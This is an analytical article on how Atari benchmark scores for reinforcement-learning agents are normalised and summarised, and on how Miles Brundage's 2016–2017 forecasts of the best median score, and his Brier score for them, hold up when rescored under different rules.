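# Summary scores for game-playing AI and how forecasts of them turned out

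## How scores on many games become one number

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets a computer program play games from the Atari 2600, a home console first sold in 1977. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have used it as a common test for more than a decade. Their papers give results for dozens of games, but readers usually compare and try to predict a single percentage, the program's median score across the games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. Several people have published forecasts of that percentage. Judging them takes some care, because the same program can have a median of 93.5% or 47.5%, and a mean of 241%, depending on how the researchers set up the test and which average they report.

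### Why Atari games, and which ones

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wanted to measure general competence, the ability of one program to do well at many tasks without being tailored to each. Researchers had mostly tested such programs on a few problems of their own making. This gave weak evidence, because people can tune a program to a handful of known problems, and because the problems tend to reflect what the field is already working on. Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to represent situations met in practice, and made by someone else. Commercial games met these requirements. Companies wrote over 500 of them for the Atari 2600, to entertain people rather than to test algorithms. The console is also very simple, with 128 bytes of working memory and 18 possible joystick actions, so a modern computer can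 run a game at up to 6,000 frames (screen images) a second, a hundred times its normal speed.

"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" used five games for tuning its methods and 50 others for the final evaluation. It started from the 381 Atari games on a Wikipedia list and kept the 123 that had a page of their own, offered a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. It then drew the 50 test games at random from these 123. Testing on separate games exposed a weakness in one method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen. It did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones. The random draw also brought in games that someone trying to make a learning program look good would not have picked. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, the best of the paper's five learning methods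 averaged 10.7 points, against a later human reference score of 4,366.7.

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested their deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from the screen image, on 49 of the original 55 games. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, added eight more, and the resulting 57 became the usual test set. Researchers also became less strict about separating tuning games from test games. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, chose their settings on Breakout, Pong and Seaquest and included those three in their 49 results. Researchers kept the rule that one algorithm, with one group of settings, must learn every game. The algorithm trains a new network from scratch for each game, so a median over 57 games summarises the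 results of 57 networks, not of one network that plays all 57 games.

### From points to percentages

Raw points from different games cannot be usefully averaged because the games' scoring ranges differ too much. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) gives a range of −21 to 21 for Pong and 0 to 999,900 for Chopper Command. In an average of the two, a small change in the Chopper Command score would outweigh the difference between the worst and best possible Pong scores.

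The remedy is to put every game on a common scale with two fixed points. Let *r* be the average score of a program that presses buttons at random and *h* the score of a human player. We want a straight line, *z* = *a·x* + *b*, that turns a raw score *x* into 0 when *x* = *r* and into 100 when *x* = *h*. Subtracting one condition from the other gives *a*(*h* − *r*) = 100, so *a* = 100/(*h* − *r*) and *b* = −*a·r*. The result is the human-normalised score:

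*z* = 100 × (*x* − *r*) / (*h* − *r*)

For Breakout, Nair and colleagues list 1.7 points for random play, 31.8 for the human and 401.2 for DQN. DQN therefore scored 399.5 points more than random play, and the human scored 30.1 more, so DQN's margin was 1,327% of the human's. In Alien, random play scored 227.8, the human 6,875.4 and DQN 3,069.3, and the same calculation gives 43%.

Dividing by *h* − *r* gives each game a weight that depends on how well one human happened to play. In the 2015 tables, the human reference in Boxing is 4.3 points and random play earns 0.1, so each further point in Boxing adds almost 24 percentage points to the score. In Alien, a program needs about 1,600 extra points for the same gain. Later tables, including the one in *Agent57* (2020), put the human Boxing score at 12.1, which lowers DQN's result in Boxing from 1,707% to just under 600% for the same raw score.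 Rounding the raw score can also change the result. In Double Dunk, where human and random play are 3.1 points apart, DQN gets 17.1% from a raw score of −18.07 and 16.1% from −18.1.

*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) makes two further objections to these measures. A linear scale treats equal gains in points as equally hard to achieve, which is false in many games. And when researchers average ratios to a reference score, changing the reference can change which algorithm ranks first. The paper criticizes the plain ratio of one score to another, but subtracting the random score first does not fix the problem, because the human score is still in the denominator.

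Bellemare and colleagues had already tried several scales. Dividing by a random player's score failed in games such as Freeway, where random play earns almost nothing, so modest scores turned into thousands. They also measured scores against the range covered by 37 very simple agents, such as one that holds the same joystick position throughout. A third scale set the worst of the compared algorithms to 0 and the best to 1 in each game, so the best algorithm got 1 even if it played badly. In Venture, one method received 1.0 for 66 points, far below human play. The researchers were wary of human reference scores because people often play without trying to maximise points and bring knowledge of the world that a program starting from nothing lacks. They included a beginner's scores on selected games, averaged over five attempts, but stated that these were not meant as an accurate human benchmark.

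The field adopted the human scale anyway, with a professional games tester instead of the beginner, under conditions that later drew criticism. The scale is still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) normalises with a fixed table of human scores, which it credits to Mnih and colleagues. But the table gives 12.1 for Boxing, while van Hasselt and colleagues used 4.3, which they took from the 2015 DQN paper.

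### Mean, median and what lies between

A researcher who has one percentage per game still has to combine them. The mean is their sum divided by the number of games. The median is the middle score when the games are ranked by score, or the average of the middle two if the number of games is even. It is also the 50th percentile; more generally, *p*% of the games score at or below the *p*-th percentile. The capped mean is the average after replacing every score above 100% with 100% and every score below 0% with 0%, so only shortfalls from the human score affect it. The score distribution is a curve rather than a single number, and it gives the share of games that score at or above each possible level.

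Two invented agents on five games show how far these can part.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0% | 110% |
| Game 2 | 0% | 120% |
| Game 3 | 150% | 150% |
| Game 4 | 300% | 160% |
| Game 5 | 5,000% | 170% |
| Median | 150% | 150% |
| Mean | 1,090% | 142% |
| Capped mean | 60% | 100% |

Agent B beats the human at every game. Agent A has learned nothing in two games but scores extremely high in one. Their medians are equal, A's mean is more than seven times B's, and B's capped mean is clearly higher than A's. Their score distributions cross, because B reaches 100% in every game and A in only three, while A reaches 200% in two games and B in none.

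You can find the mean, the capped mean and the median from the curve. If no score is negative, each game adds a horizontal strip to the area under the curve. The strip is as long as the game's score and as high as its share of the games (one fifth here), so the whole area equals the mean. The area to the left of 100% is the capped mean, and the median is the score at which the curve falls through one half. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend printing such curves for this reason. They concede that on benchmarks with many tasks the curves of two methods usually cross somewhere, so ranking the methods requires a single number. They prefer the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of all scores.

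One game distorted the mean in the first set of results from Bellemare and colleagues, who compared five ways of turning a game into inputs for the same learning algorithm. In Zaxxon, a shooting game, the best of the simple baseline agents scored 2.0 points, while LSH, a method that gives similar-looking screens the same description, scored 3,365.1. On a scale where the best baseline counts as 1, that is nearly 1,700, which adds more than 30 to LSH's average over all games. LSH therefore looked far better than the other methods on the mean but unremarkable on the median. Game-by-game significance tests supported the median result. BASS, which records which colours appear in which part of the screen, did better than LSH on 36 games and worse on 17.

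The DQN results of 2015 have the same shape on the human scale. Counting from the scores that Nair and colleagues print for its 49 games gives this distribution:

| Level | Games at or above it | Share of the 49 games |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 90% |
| 50% | 37 | 76% |
| 100% | 23 | 47% |
| 200% | 14 | 29% |
| 1,000% | 3 | 6% |

DQN's mean score across the 49 games is 241%. Three games (Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout) account for almost half of the summed scores, and without them the mean would be about 136%. The capped mean is 72%. The median is 93.5%, DQN's score in Fishing Derby, which ranks 25th of the 49 games. In about a tenth of the games, DQN scores 7.3% (its score in Asteroids) or less.

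Because the median is one game's score, it can miss large changes in the others. If DQN had played Fishing Derby perfectly, the median would have risen only to 97.5%, the score of the next game up, Enduro. All 24 games below Fishing Derby could have fallen to zero without changing the median. On the full set of 57 games, the same is true of the lowest 28, or 49% of the test. The median can also miss real progress on hard games. *The Reactor* (2017) gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, where scoring 2,500 points does no more for a program's median than scoring zero. Typical medians are between 100% and 250%, and both scores are below human level, so both fall below the median. Fan adds that researchers can exploit this by adjusting an algorithm to the games near the median, and advises them to report the mean as well. Reporting both is better than reporting one, but in the five-game example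 neither figure would show that Agent A had failed completely at two games. The capped mean would at least have hinted at this, though it stops rising once every game has reached human level.

### Where play begins

All the DQN figures above come from tests with "no-op starts" (a no-op is an action without effect). The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same button presses always produce the same game. A program could in principle memorise one long sequence of moves without learning to react to the screen. To vary the opening a little, the tester has the program do nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, before it takes control. In these tests, play then lasted at most five minutes, or 18,000 frames.

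Nair and colleagues thought that test was too easy and introduced human starts. They took 100 positions per game from a human professional's play, started the program from each one, and counted only the points it earned from there. Each game could last up to 30 minutes, including the human's play. DQN's score in Zaxxon fell from 54% to 4%. According to the summary by van Hasselt and colleagues, its median over the 49 games fell from 93.5% to 47.5%, and its mean from 241% to 122%. Its score in Fishing Derby, previously the median game, hardly changed (91%), but its scores in so many other games fell that Battle Zone became the median game.

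Memorised openings may not explain the whole drop, because the two tests also differ in length and in their reference scores, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. It does show that the test conditions can matter more than the algorithm. Gorila, a version of DQN that Nair and colleagues trained with 100 copies playing in parallel, had a median of 96% from no-op starts, barely above DQN. From human starts its median was 78%, 30 points above DQN.

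With human starts, the formula also breaks down in Video Pinball, where the human reference score (15,641 points) is lower than the score from random play (20,452). This makes the denominator negative, so a better player gets a lower normalized score, and Gorila's 112,093 points become −1,905%. Nair and colleagues print the figure without its minus sign in their table and leave the game out of their chart.

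### What a forecast has to pin down

Suppose someone had forecast in 2014 that a program would pass a median of 90% on Atari before the end of 2015. DQN's score from no-op starts would make the forecast true. Its score from human starts would not, although Double DQN, the improved version by van Hasselt and colleagues, reached 88.4% from human starts, and 116.7% after they adjusted its settings. Resolution, the decision after the date about whether a forecast came true, would depend on a detail that the forecaster never mentioned. A checkable forecast of a summary score must specify at least the following.

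- The statistic. "Median" alone is not enough. The usual method averages the training runs of each game first and then takes the median over games. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) describes sorting the scores of all games and all runs together and taking the middle of that longer list, which can give a different number.
- The set of games, with the human and random scores that go with it. Besides the sets of 49 and 57, recent papers report on 51 games, on 55 (*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024)) and on 58 (*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024), which measures against the best result on record in its comparison and not against a human). *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) describes formulas that estimate the 57-game median from only ten games, or three. An estimate of that kind should not settle a forecast about the real thing unless the forecaster allowed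 for it.
- The training budget, usually in frames. The customary 200 million frames correspond to 38.5 days of continuous play, as Fan calculates. A forecast without a limit is partly a forecast of how much computing someone will pay for.
- The rules of the test. These include the type of start and the length of play, but also which version of the program counts. *Rainbow* (2017) reports the snapshot that scored highest at any point in training. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) averages the last three evaluations, and its authors expect this to give lower scores than picking the best.
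- The date, and the event that it refers to. The paper that introduced the ALE went online in 2012 and appeared in a journal in 2013.

A forecast that meets these conditions can still be vague about confidence. "The median will be 150%" will almost certainly not be exactly right, and it doesn't show how large an error would surprise the forecaster. A probability for a definite event is easier to score. The common measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0.

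Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the median will pass 100% by a certain date, and a 30% chance that it will pass 200%. The median reaches 140%. The first event happened, so its squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The second did not, so its squared error is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The Brier score is the average of the two, 0.065. Someone who answered 50% to both questions would get 0.25 whatever happened. If the forecaster had given 95% to the 200% mark, the squared error on that question would have been 0.9025 and the Brier score 0.47, far worse than answering 50% to both.

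Squaring the gap also gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the penalty is lowest at *q* = *p*. Telling skill from luck takes many forecasts, though, and they should not all depend on the same event, as they do in the example, where one unexpectedly strong program would have settled both questions.

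## Forecasts of the best median Atari score for 2016 and 2017

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, forecast the best median Atari score for 2016 and 2017 and then graded his forecasts publicly. He published his probabilities, his reasons for most of his rulings and the calculation behind his Brier score, so anyone can redo the grading, which changes some of the results. The 2016 forecast, which he counted as roughly right, was probably wrong. His two median forecasts for 2017 came true only because one new system trained on more than a hundred times the usual amount of experience.

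### Two lines through the scores of early 2016

In April 2016 he plotted the best mean and the best median that any single algorithm had reached across several dozen Atari games, and extrapolated each series both linearly and exponentially. A linear extrapolation adds the same number of percentage points every year, while an exponential one multiplies the score by the same factor. The two soon give very different forecasts. If a median had risen from 100% to 150% in one year, the linear extrapolation would give 200% a year later and 250% the year after, while the exponential one would give 225% and about 338%.

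In May he used the plot of medians to make a forecast. He wrote on Twitter that if progress on Atari was fairly predictable, the median score from no-op starts would be "in the vicinity of 190-250%" by the end of the year. He had assumed that new results would fall between the two lines.

Brundage named the statistic, the type of start and the date, which made this forecast more specific than most of its kind. He didn't set a training budget or say whether researchers could adjust their settings for each game. He also gave no probability, so the forecast has no Brier score. The width of the range reflects doubt about which curve to use, but not how far individual results scatter around either curve. Brundage knew this, and noted beside the April plot that a serious version would include error bars.

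In January 2017 he judged that the forecast was "fairly accurate". By his reading of the graph, the scores from two papers that DeepMind had submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR fell roughly at the bottom and the top of his range. He had downloaded all his tweets, searched them for words such as "forecast", "predict" and "expect", and commented on a long list of other predictions, several of which he called vague or wrong. He therefore doesn't seem to have chosen this forecast for review because it turned out well.

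A year later, Brundage (2018) wrote in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* that the best median score of 2016 was about 150%, or about 250% "with per-game hyperparameter tuning". Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how strongly each new experience changes the network. Brundage cited no paper for either figure, but two DeepMind papers from November 2016 report matching scores.

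The lower figure matches that of PGQL, which O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016) built on A3C in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*. In A3C, an algorithm from earlier that year, many copies of an agent play at the same time and jointly update one network. In PGQL, each copy also learns from a store of its own past play. Its median over 57 games was 145.6% and its mean was 877.2%, which Brundage listed in January 2017 as the best mean to date. The researchers used the same settings for all games, but they trained five times on each game and kept the best run, which raises the result. If the scores of repeated runs were normally distributed, the best of five would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above their mean.

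The higher figure comes from UNREAL, the agent introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016). UNREAL also started from A3C, but besides learning to score in the game, it learned tasks such as changing the picture in each part of the screen and predicting whether the next frame would bring a reward. The paper reports a median of 250% and a mean of 880%. For these results, the researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings on every game, and their performance curves average the best three, which breaks the usual rule of using one group of settings for all games.

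A later comparison makes the 2016 forecast look worse. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists the medians of earlier systems for both types of start. The table below combines these figures with those for PGQL from O'Donoghue and colleagues, who call the easier condition "random starts".

| System | Settings | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|---|
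| PGQL | same for all games | 145.6% | 103.3% |
| Prioritized Dueling DQN | same for all games | 172% | 115% |
| UNREAL | tuned for each game | 331% | 250% |

None of the three systems scored between 190% and 250% from no-op starts. Without tuning for each game, Prioritized Dueling DQN did best with 172%, 18 points below the range, and PGQL was 44 points below it. Prioritized Dueling DQN is a descendant of DQN, and Jaderberg and colleagues had already named it as one of the systems to beat. With tuning, UNREAL scored 81 points above the range. The 250% that seemed to confirm the top of the range came from human starts, not the no-op starts in the forecast. Brundage could hardly have noticed this in January 2017, because Jaderberg and colleagues do not name the type of start where they report the figure.

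The phrase "in the vicinity of" is imprecise, and 172% is not far from 190%. Still, the forecast holds only if we both allow per-game tuning and switch to the harder test.

### The forecasts for 2017

In January 2017 Brundage extended the lines by another year and this time added probabilities. He thought the new points might show exponential growth in the median. He gave an 80% probability to a median score of 300–500%, which covered both linear growth and one rate of exponential growth, and a 60% probability to 400–500%, which only the exponential curve would reach. He expected the curve to flatten eventually because each test game lasts a limited time, which limits the possible score, but he had not worked out the maximum.

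He made three more forecasts about Atari, and a year later he judged all five with help from Marc Bellemare, first author on the paper that introduced the ALE.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Result behind the ruling | Ruling | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best median between 300% and 500% | 80% | Ape-X, 434% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median between 400% and 500% | 60% | Ape-X, 434% | True | 0.16 |
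| Best mean between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | Means above 1,500% in 2017 work | True | 0.16 |
| Above 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | No reliable score that high | False | 0.49 |
| A3C's score with 5% of A3C's data | 70% | Rainbow's learning curve | True | 0.09 |

In January 2017 he wrote that only the higher of the two new medians, UNREAL's 250%, counted because he was interested in the highest reported score, and he extended the curve from there. In the 2018 review he explained that he had meant a system with a single set of hyperparameters for all games, which excludes UNREAL. The best score under that rule was 172%. Reaching a median of 300% requires a rise of almost three quarters from 172%, compared with one fifth from 250%.

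For the mean, he had found that past scores followed a steeper exponential curve than the one he drew in April 2016, and he chose a very wide range because he was unsure how steep it was. That forecast also depended on very few games. In the table by O'Donoghue and colleagues, PGQL scores 16,217% in Atlantis, a shooting game. This is almost a third of the sum of its scores over 57 games, and without it the mean falls from 877% to about 603%. If the Atlantis score alone had risen to about 51,700%, the mean would have reached 1,500% and the forecast would have come true.

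### The price of 434%

*Rainbow*, which DeepMind researchers posted in October 2017, reported the best median for an amount of training comparable to that in earlier papers. It combines six improvements to DQN that other papers had tested separately. Its median from no-op starts was 223%, well short of 300%. Both median forecasts would have been false without Ape-X, the system of Horgan and colleagues.

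Ape-X separates playing from learning. In the main experiment, 360 "actors" each ran on their own processor core, played their own copy of a game at about 139 frames per second, and sent their experience to a shared memory. A single learner, running on a graphics processor (GPU), drew from that memory to update the network, and the actors fetched the latest version about every 2.8 seconds. Each actor marked its experiences by how far they departed from the network's predictions, so that the learner could concentrate on the surprising ones. The actors also differed in how often they tried random moves, which gave the learner more varied play.

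| System | Training time per game | Frames per game | Hardware | Median, no-op starts | Median, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 10 days | 200 million | 1 GPU | 223% | 153% |
| Ape-X | 5 days | 22,800 million | 376 cores, 1 GPU | 434% | 358% |

Ape-X finished in half the time but used 114 times as many frames, equivalent to about twelve years of play per game at the console's normal speed.

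Bellemare agreed that these were the best results he knew of, but he doubted that they measured progress in AI technology. He wrote to Brundage that these methods use far more computing power than earlier ones, so comparing their scores with older ones is "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". If computation had been equal, he would have answered no to the forecasts, although he saw significant progress on nearly all the measures. He conceded that there is a case for making such methods work on large distributed systems.

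Brundage replied that the forecasts were true as stated, because he had set no limit on computation, but he accepted that a reader who did not know how much had been used might think that more progress had occurred than really had. The high means of 2017 raised the same problem on a smaller scale, since they came from 300 million frames per game, where 100 or 200 million was typical. He also thought it reasonable to guess that Rainbow would have passed 300% with longer training or a few more additions, but nobody had tested this when he wrote.

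An experiment by Horgan and colleagues supports Bellemare's view. They trained Ape-X for 35 hours on six games with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 actors. Scores rose consistently with the number of actors, although the learner made the same number of updates each time, so more experience was enough to raise the scores without changing the algorithm. But hardware alone doesn't explain Ape-X's median of 434%, because Gorila also used many parallel copies and its median was only 96%.

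Brundage left out UNREAL because its researchers had tuned it for each game, but kept Ape-X despite the amount of computation it used. There is some tension between these choices, because UNREAL's tuning also used computation. Horgan and colleagues list UNREAL at 250 million frames per game. If all 50 combinations of settings ran for that long, the search used 12.5 billion frames per game, over half of Ape-X's total. The better reason for treating them differently is that Ape-X learned every game with the same settings, so its score is at least evidence about one method.

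I find his ruling correct on the wording, and Bellemare's objection correct about what the number means.

Comparing *Rainbow* with Prioritized Dueling DQN is a fairer way to measure how much the algorithms had improved, because both trained on 200 million frames with one GPU. The median rose from 172% for Prioritized Dueling DQN to 223% for *Rainbow*, a gain of 51 percentage points. Ape-X's gain over Prioritized Dueling DQN was 262 percentage points.

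Two further details could have changed the rulings. The January 2017 forecasts did not repeat the condition of no-op starts. Ape-X's median from human starts was 358%, which would make the 300–500% forecast true and the 400–500% forecast false. The result also came close to the end of 2017. The paper by Horgan and colleagues is dated March 2018, but Brundage cited its 434% median on 4 January 2018 as a recently announced result.

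### How much data A3C used

Brundage's forecast about learning speed was that some agent would match A3C's score with 5% of A3C's data. He reasoned that UNREAL already learned about ten times as fast as A3C, so doubling that speed would be enough. But Jaderberg and colleagues measured the tenfold speed-up in Labyrinth, DeepMind's set of three-dimensional mazes and arenas. For Atari, they claim only a significant improvement in speed in their conclusion.

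Settling the forecast depends on how many frames A3C used, and the published record was unclear. O'Donoghue and colleagues trained for 200 million frames and cite the A3C paper for that length, so five per cent would be 10 million frames. Brundage used the same threshold and judged by eye, from the learning curve in *Rainbow*, that Rainbow had passed A3C's level by that point.

Bellemare first assumed that A3C had trained on 320 million frames and judged that Rainbow needed 7–8% of that, or roughly 22 to 26 million, which meant the forecast had narrowly failed. After comparing curves and scores from two other papers, he raised his A3C estimate to about one billion frames. This fits A3C's four days of training on 16 cores if each core processed about 180 frames per second. Five per cent of a billion is 50 million frames, and Rainbow passed every system in its comparison within 44 million,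 so he changed his answer to yes.

The two men agreed on the ruling but disagreed about the evidence for it. If A3C used 200 million frames and Bellemare read the curve correctly, Rainbow needed 11–13% of A3C's data and the forecast was false. A3C's score is also uncertain. Horgan and colleagues list its median as 117% from human starts, but O'Donoghue and colleagues got 58.3% in the same condition when they trained A3C themselves.

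### The miss on Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a hard-exploration game, where an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it earns any points. Brundage gave a 70% chance that an algorithm would exceed 120% of the human score on it by the end of 2017, which is about 5,240 points if random play earns nothing. He thought the forecast would surprise casual observers more than specialists, because some scores were already close to DeepMind's 75% threshold for "human-level" play.

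The forecaster counted his forecast as wrong, although he hadn't specified whether it referred to an average over runs or the best run. After publishing it, he noticed a 2016 paper, co-authored by Bellemare, in which a single training run had scored well over 120%. Other runs, with different random starts and settings, did not reproduce the result. If the best run counted, the forecast would already have been true when he made it. He ruled that it didn't count because papers typically report some average over runs.

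That rule is sensible, but his figure of about 150% for the best median of 2016 does not follow it, because PGQL's score used the best of five runs in every game. The best median passed 400% in a year when no agent reliably mastered this game, and no agent beat the human reference in all 57 games until 2020.

### Recomputing the Brier score

Brundage reported a Brier score of 0.22 and called it slightly better than chance. Besides the five Atari forecasts, his sum contains seven terms on other subjects:

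- No human-level AI by the end of the year (95%, true).
- No human victory over AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in a five-game match (90%, true).
- Mean and median scores above 120% in Labyrinth (60%, true). He removed two new tasks from a 2017 paper to keep the original set of 13, and got a mean of 165% and a median of 133.5%.
- An impressive result in transfer learning, the reuse of skills from one task in another (70%, false).
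- A contribution to that result from one of two named techniques (60%, not applicable).
- Speech recognition better than the average human on most benchmarks (60%, false).
- A program using deep learning among the top three in the annual StarCraft competition (60%, false). One came fourth.

The forecaster wrote that he would leave out the forecast about the two techniques because it depended on an impressive result that never came. His published formula mistakenly includes it as a miss, with a penalty of 0.36. The twelve penalties in the formula add up to 2.6825, for an average score of 0.224. Without the extra term, the remaining eleven add up to 2.3225 and average 0.211, so including it made his forecasts look slightly less accurate than they were.

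The Atari forecasts can be scored separately, and under different rules.

| Forecasts and rule | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All, as published | 12 | 0.22 |
| All, without the excluded term | 11 | 0.21 |
| Subjects other than Atari | 6 | 0.23 |
| Atari, by his rulings | 5 | 0.19 |
| Atari, with medians from human starts | 5 | 0.23 |
| Atari, with the three score forecasts judged at equal computation | 5 | 0.39 |

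In the last row, both median forecasts and the mean forecast become false, and their total penalty rises from 0.36 to 1.36. Atari was his better subject, but this change makes his Atari forecasts score far worse than answering 50% every time. If the forecast about A3C's data also failed, the score would be 0.47.

His score of 0.21 is near 0.25, but it is only slightly higher than he could have expected if his probabilities had been exactly right. When a forecaster states the correct probability *p*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for a forecast at 60% and 0.16 for one at 80%. Over his eleven forecasts this averages 0.19. His probabilities also implied that 7.75 of the eleven forecasts would come true, and by his own rulings seven did, which makes him only a little overconfident. He was badly overconfident if the forecasts are judged at equal computation, because only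 four came true.

Eleven forecasts are too few to settle which description is right, and these provide less evidence than eleven independent forecasts would. The two median forecasts overlap, since any result between 400% and 500% is also between 300% and 500%. Together they assign 60% to a median of 400–500%, 20% to one of 300–400%, and 20% to anything else. Ape-X's 434% made both true, but both become false if results are compared at equal computation. If we average their two penalties and count the pair as one forecast, the Atari score becomes 0.21 by his rulings and 0.36 at equal computation. The mean is not fully independent of the median either, because a better learning method tends to raise scores across many games.

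### Where the errors came from

Brundage looked for patterns in his mistakes and found that his forecasts based on quantitative trends had been more accurate than those based on other evidence. He thought he had deferred too much to a few optimistic experts on Montezuma's Revenge and speech recognition. He suspected he had done so because he spent much of his time with people who worried about AI's effects on society, some of them because they expected rapid progress. On transfer learning, he had taken the topic's popularity as a sign that results were near, but researchers may work on a problem because it is hard. He had also done better in fields he knew well, including Atari.

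His rulings support the first of these lessons. The three forecasts he drew from trends have an average penalty of 0.12, compared with 0.49 for Montezuma's Revenge, 0.49 for transfer learning and 0.36 for speech recognition. But at equal computation, the average for the trend forecasts is 0.45, and their advantage over expert opinion largely disappears. Both the lesson and any account of the trend after 2017 therefore depend on the question he and Bellemare had discussed.

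He also noticed that he had overestimated progress in every miss. He connected this with Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. But he pointed out that some of his questions could miss in only one direction. A forecast that a score will exceed 120%, for example, can fail only if progress is too slow. All four of his misses were on questions of this kind. The forecasts with an upper limit, such as 500% for the median, could have failed in either direction, and he judged that all of them came true. The misses are therefore weak evidence that he was too optimistic in general. The failure of all three range forecasts at equal computation would be better evidence, because those results could have been too high as well as too low.

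Some of the ambiguity came not from his wording but from papers in the field, which often left out test conditions or scores at intermediate points in training. That is why the ruling on A3C's data took so much guesswork. In 2017 a project at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tried to gather such results in one place. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) drew partly on data that Brundage had collected with Jack Clark, and labelled Atari scores by type of start. The project stopped updating its collection after 2017.

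## The Atari median after 2017 under different training budgets, human baselines and rules

Following the Atari median after 2017 requires piecing it together from separate papers. The training budget affects it most. In November 2019 the best median was 2,041% with no limit on training and 731% with 200 million frames per game, both from versions of the same system. The human reference scores, the time limit for each game and even a stray digit in a table also affect the median.

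### Best medians with and without a limit on frames

Both series begin with DQN, published in February 2015. Horgan and colleagues list its median as 79% over 57 games from no-op starts, compared with 93.5% on the original 49. The first series has no limit on training. The last column converts frames into time at the console's normal speed.

| System | Date | Median | Frames per game | Playing time |
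|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 79% | 0.2 billion | 39 days |
| Ape-X | late 2017 | 434% | 22.8 billion | 12 years |
| R2D2 | May 2019 | 1,342% or 1,936% | 10 billion or more | 5 years or more |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 2,041% | 20 billion | 11 years |
| Agent57 | March 2020 | 1,933% | 100 billion | 53 years |

R2D2 keeps Ape-X's separate actors and learner but gives the network a memory of earlier frames. Its two medians come from different training runs. Fan got 1,342% using the scores in R2D2's original paper, while *Agent57* retrained R2D2 and got 1,936%. Fan notes that R2D2 has many versions. Fan's table also misplaces a decimal point, listing a Phoenix score of 811,621.6 as 125.11% instead of 12,511%, but correcting it raises the median by at most 15 percentage points.

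DeepMind's MuZero learns a model of each game without being given the rules, and uses it to search ahead before it moves. To test where its advantage comes from, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed the search and trained MuZero in the manner of R2D2 on one game, Ms. Pacman. This version matched R2D2's final score but learned more slowly than the full MuZero and ended far below it. Search mattered much less during play than during training. A fully trained MuZero did well in Atari even when it picked moves straight from its network, and its scores stopped improving at around 100 simulated continuations per move. The researchers suspect that search mainly helps by giving the network better examples to learn from.

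MuZero used slightly fewer frames than Ape-X, so more experience cannot explain the rise from 434% to 2,041%. Bellemare's complaint that Ape-X's score measured resources therefore doesn't apply to MuZero in the same form. It may still apply in part, because MuZero searches before every move, which takes computing power that a count of frames doesn't include.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human reference in all 57 games, but another agent in the same paper, R2D2 (bandit), had a higher median, at 2,358%. R2D2 (bandit) is R2D2 with an added controller that tries several settings for how much weight to give distant rewards and favours whichever has recently earned the most points.

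The second series holds experience at 200 million frames per game.

| System | Date | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 79% |
| Rainbow | October 2017 | 223% or 231% |
| LASER | September 2019 | 431% or 455% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | November 2019 | 731% |
| Muesli | April 2021 | about 1,040% |
| GDI-H³ | 2021 | 1,146% |

LASER trains on experience that many actors share. MuZero Reanalyze searches stored games again with the latest version of the network, so that it learns more from each frame. Muesli, by Matteo Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind, also learns a model but chooses its moves without searching. GDI-H³ keeps a large family of ways to play and adjusts how often it uses each one to gather experience during training. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) reports its median. Fan also wrote the review that ranks GDI-H³ highly.

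Rainbow and LASER each have two medians in this table. *Rainbow* reports 223%, but Schrittwieser and colleagues list the system at 231%. Fan also got 231% by combining the raw scores from *Rainbow* with the human and random scores from *Agent57*, so the gap probably comes from different reference scores. For LASER, Schrittwieser and colleagues report 431% and Fan calculates 455%. The MuZero paper also compares UNREAL's 250%, measured from human starts, with a Rainbow median measured from no-op starts.

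MuZero's median was 2.8 times as high with a hundred times as many frames. The two versions also differ in other ways, so this is only a rough estimate of the effect of the extra training. It suggests that a forecaster who doesn't specify the training budget could be wrong by a factor of almost three even after predicting the algorithm correctly.

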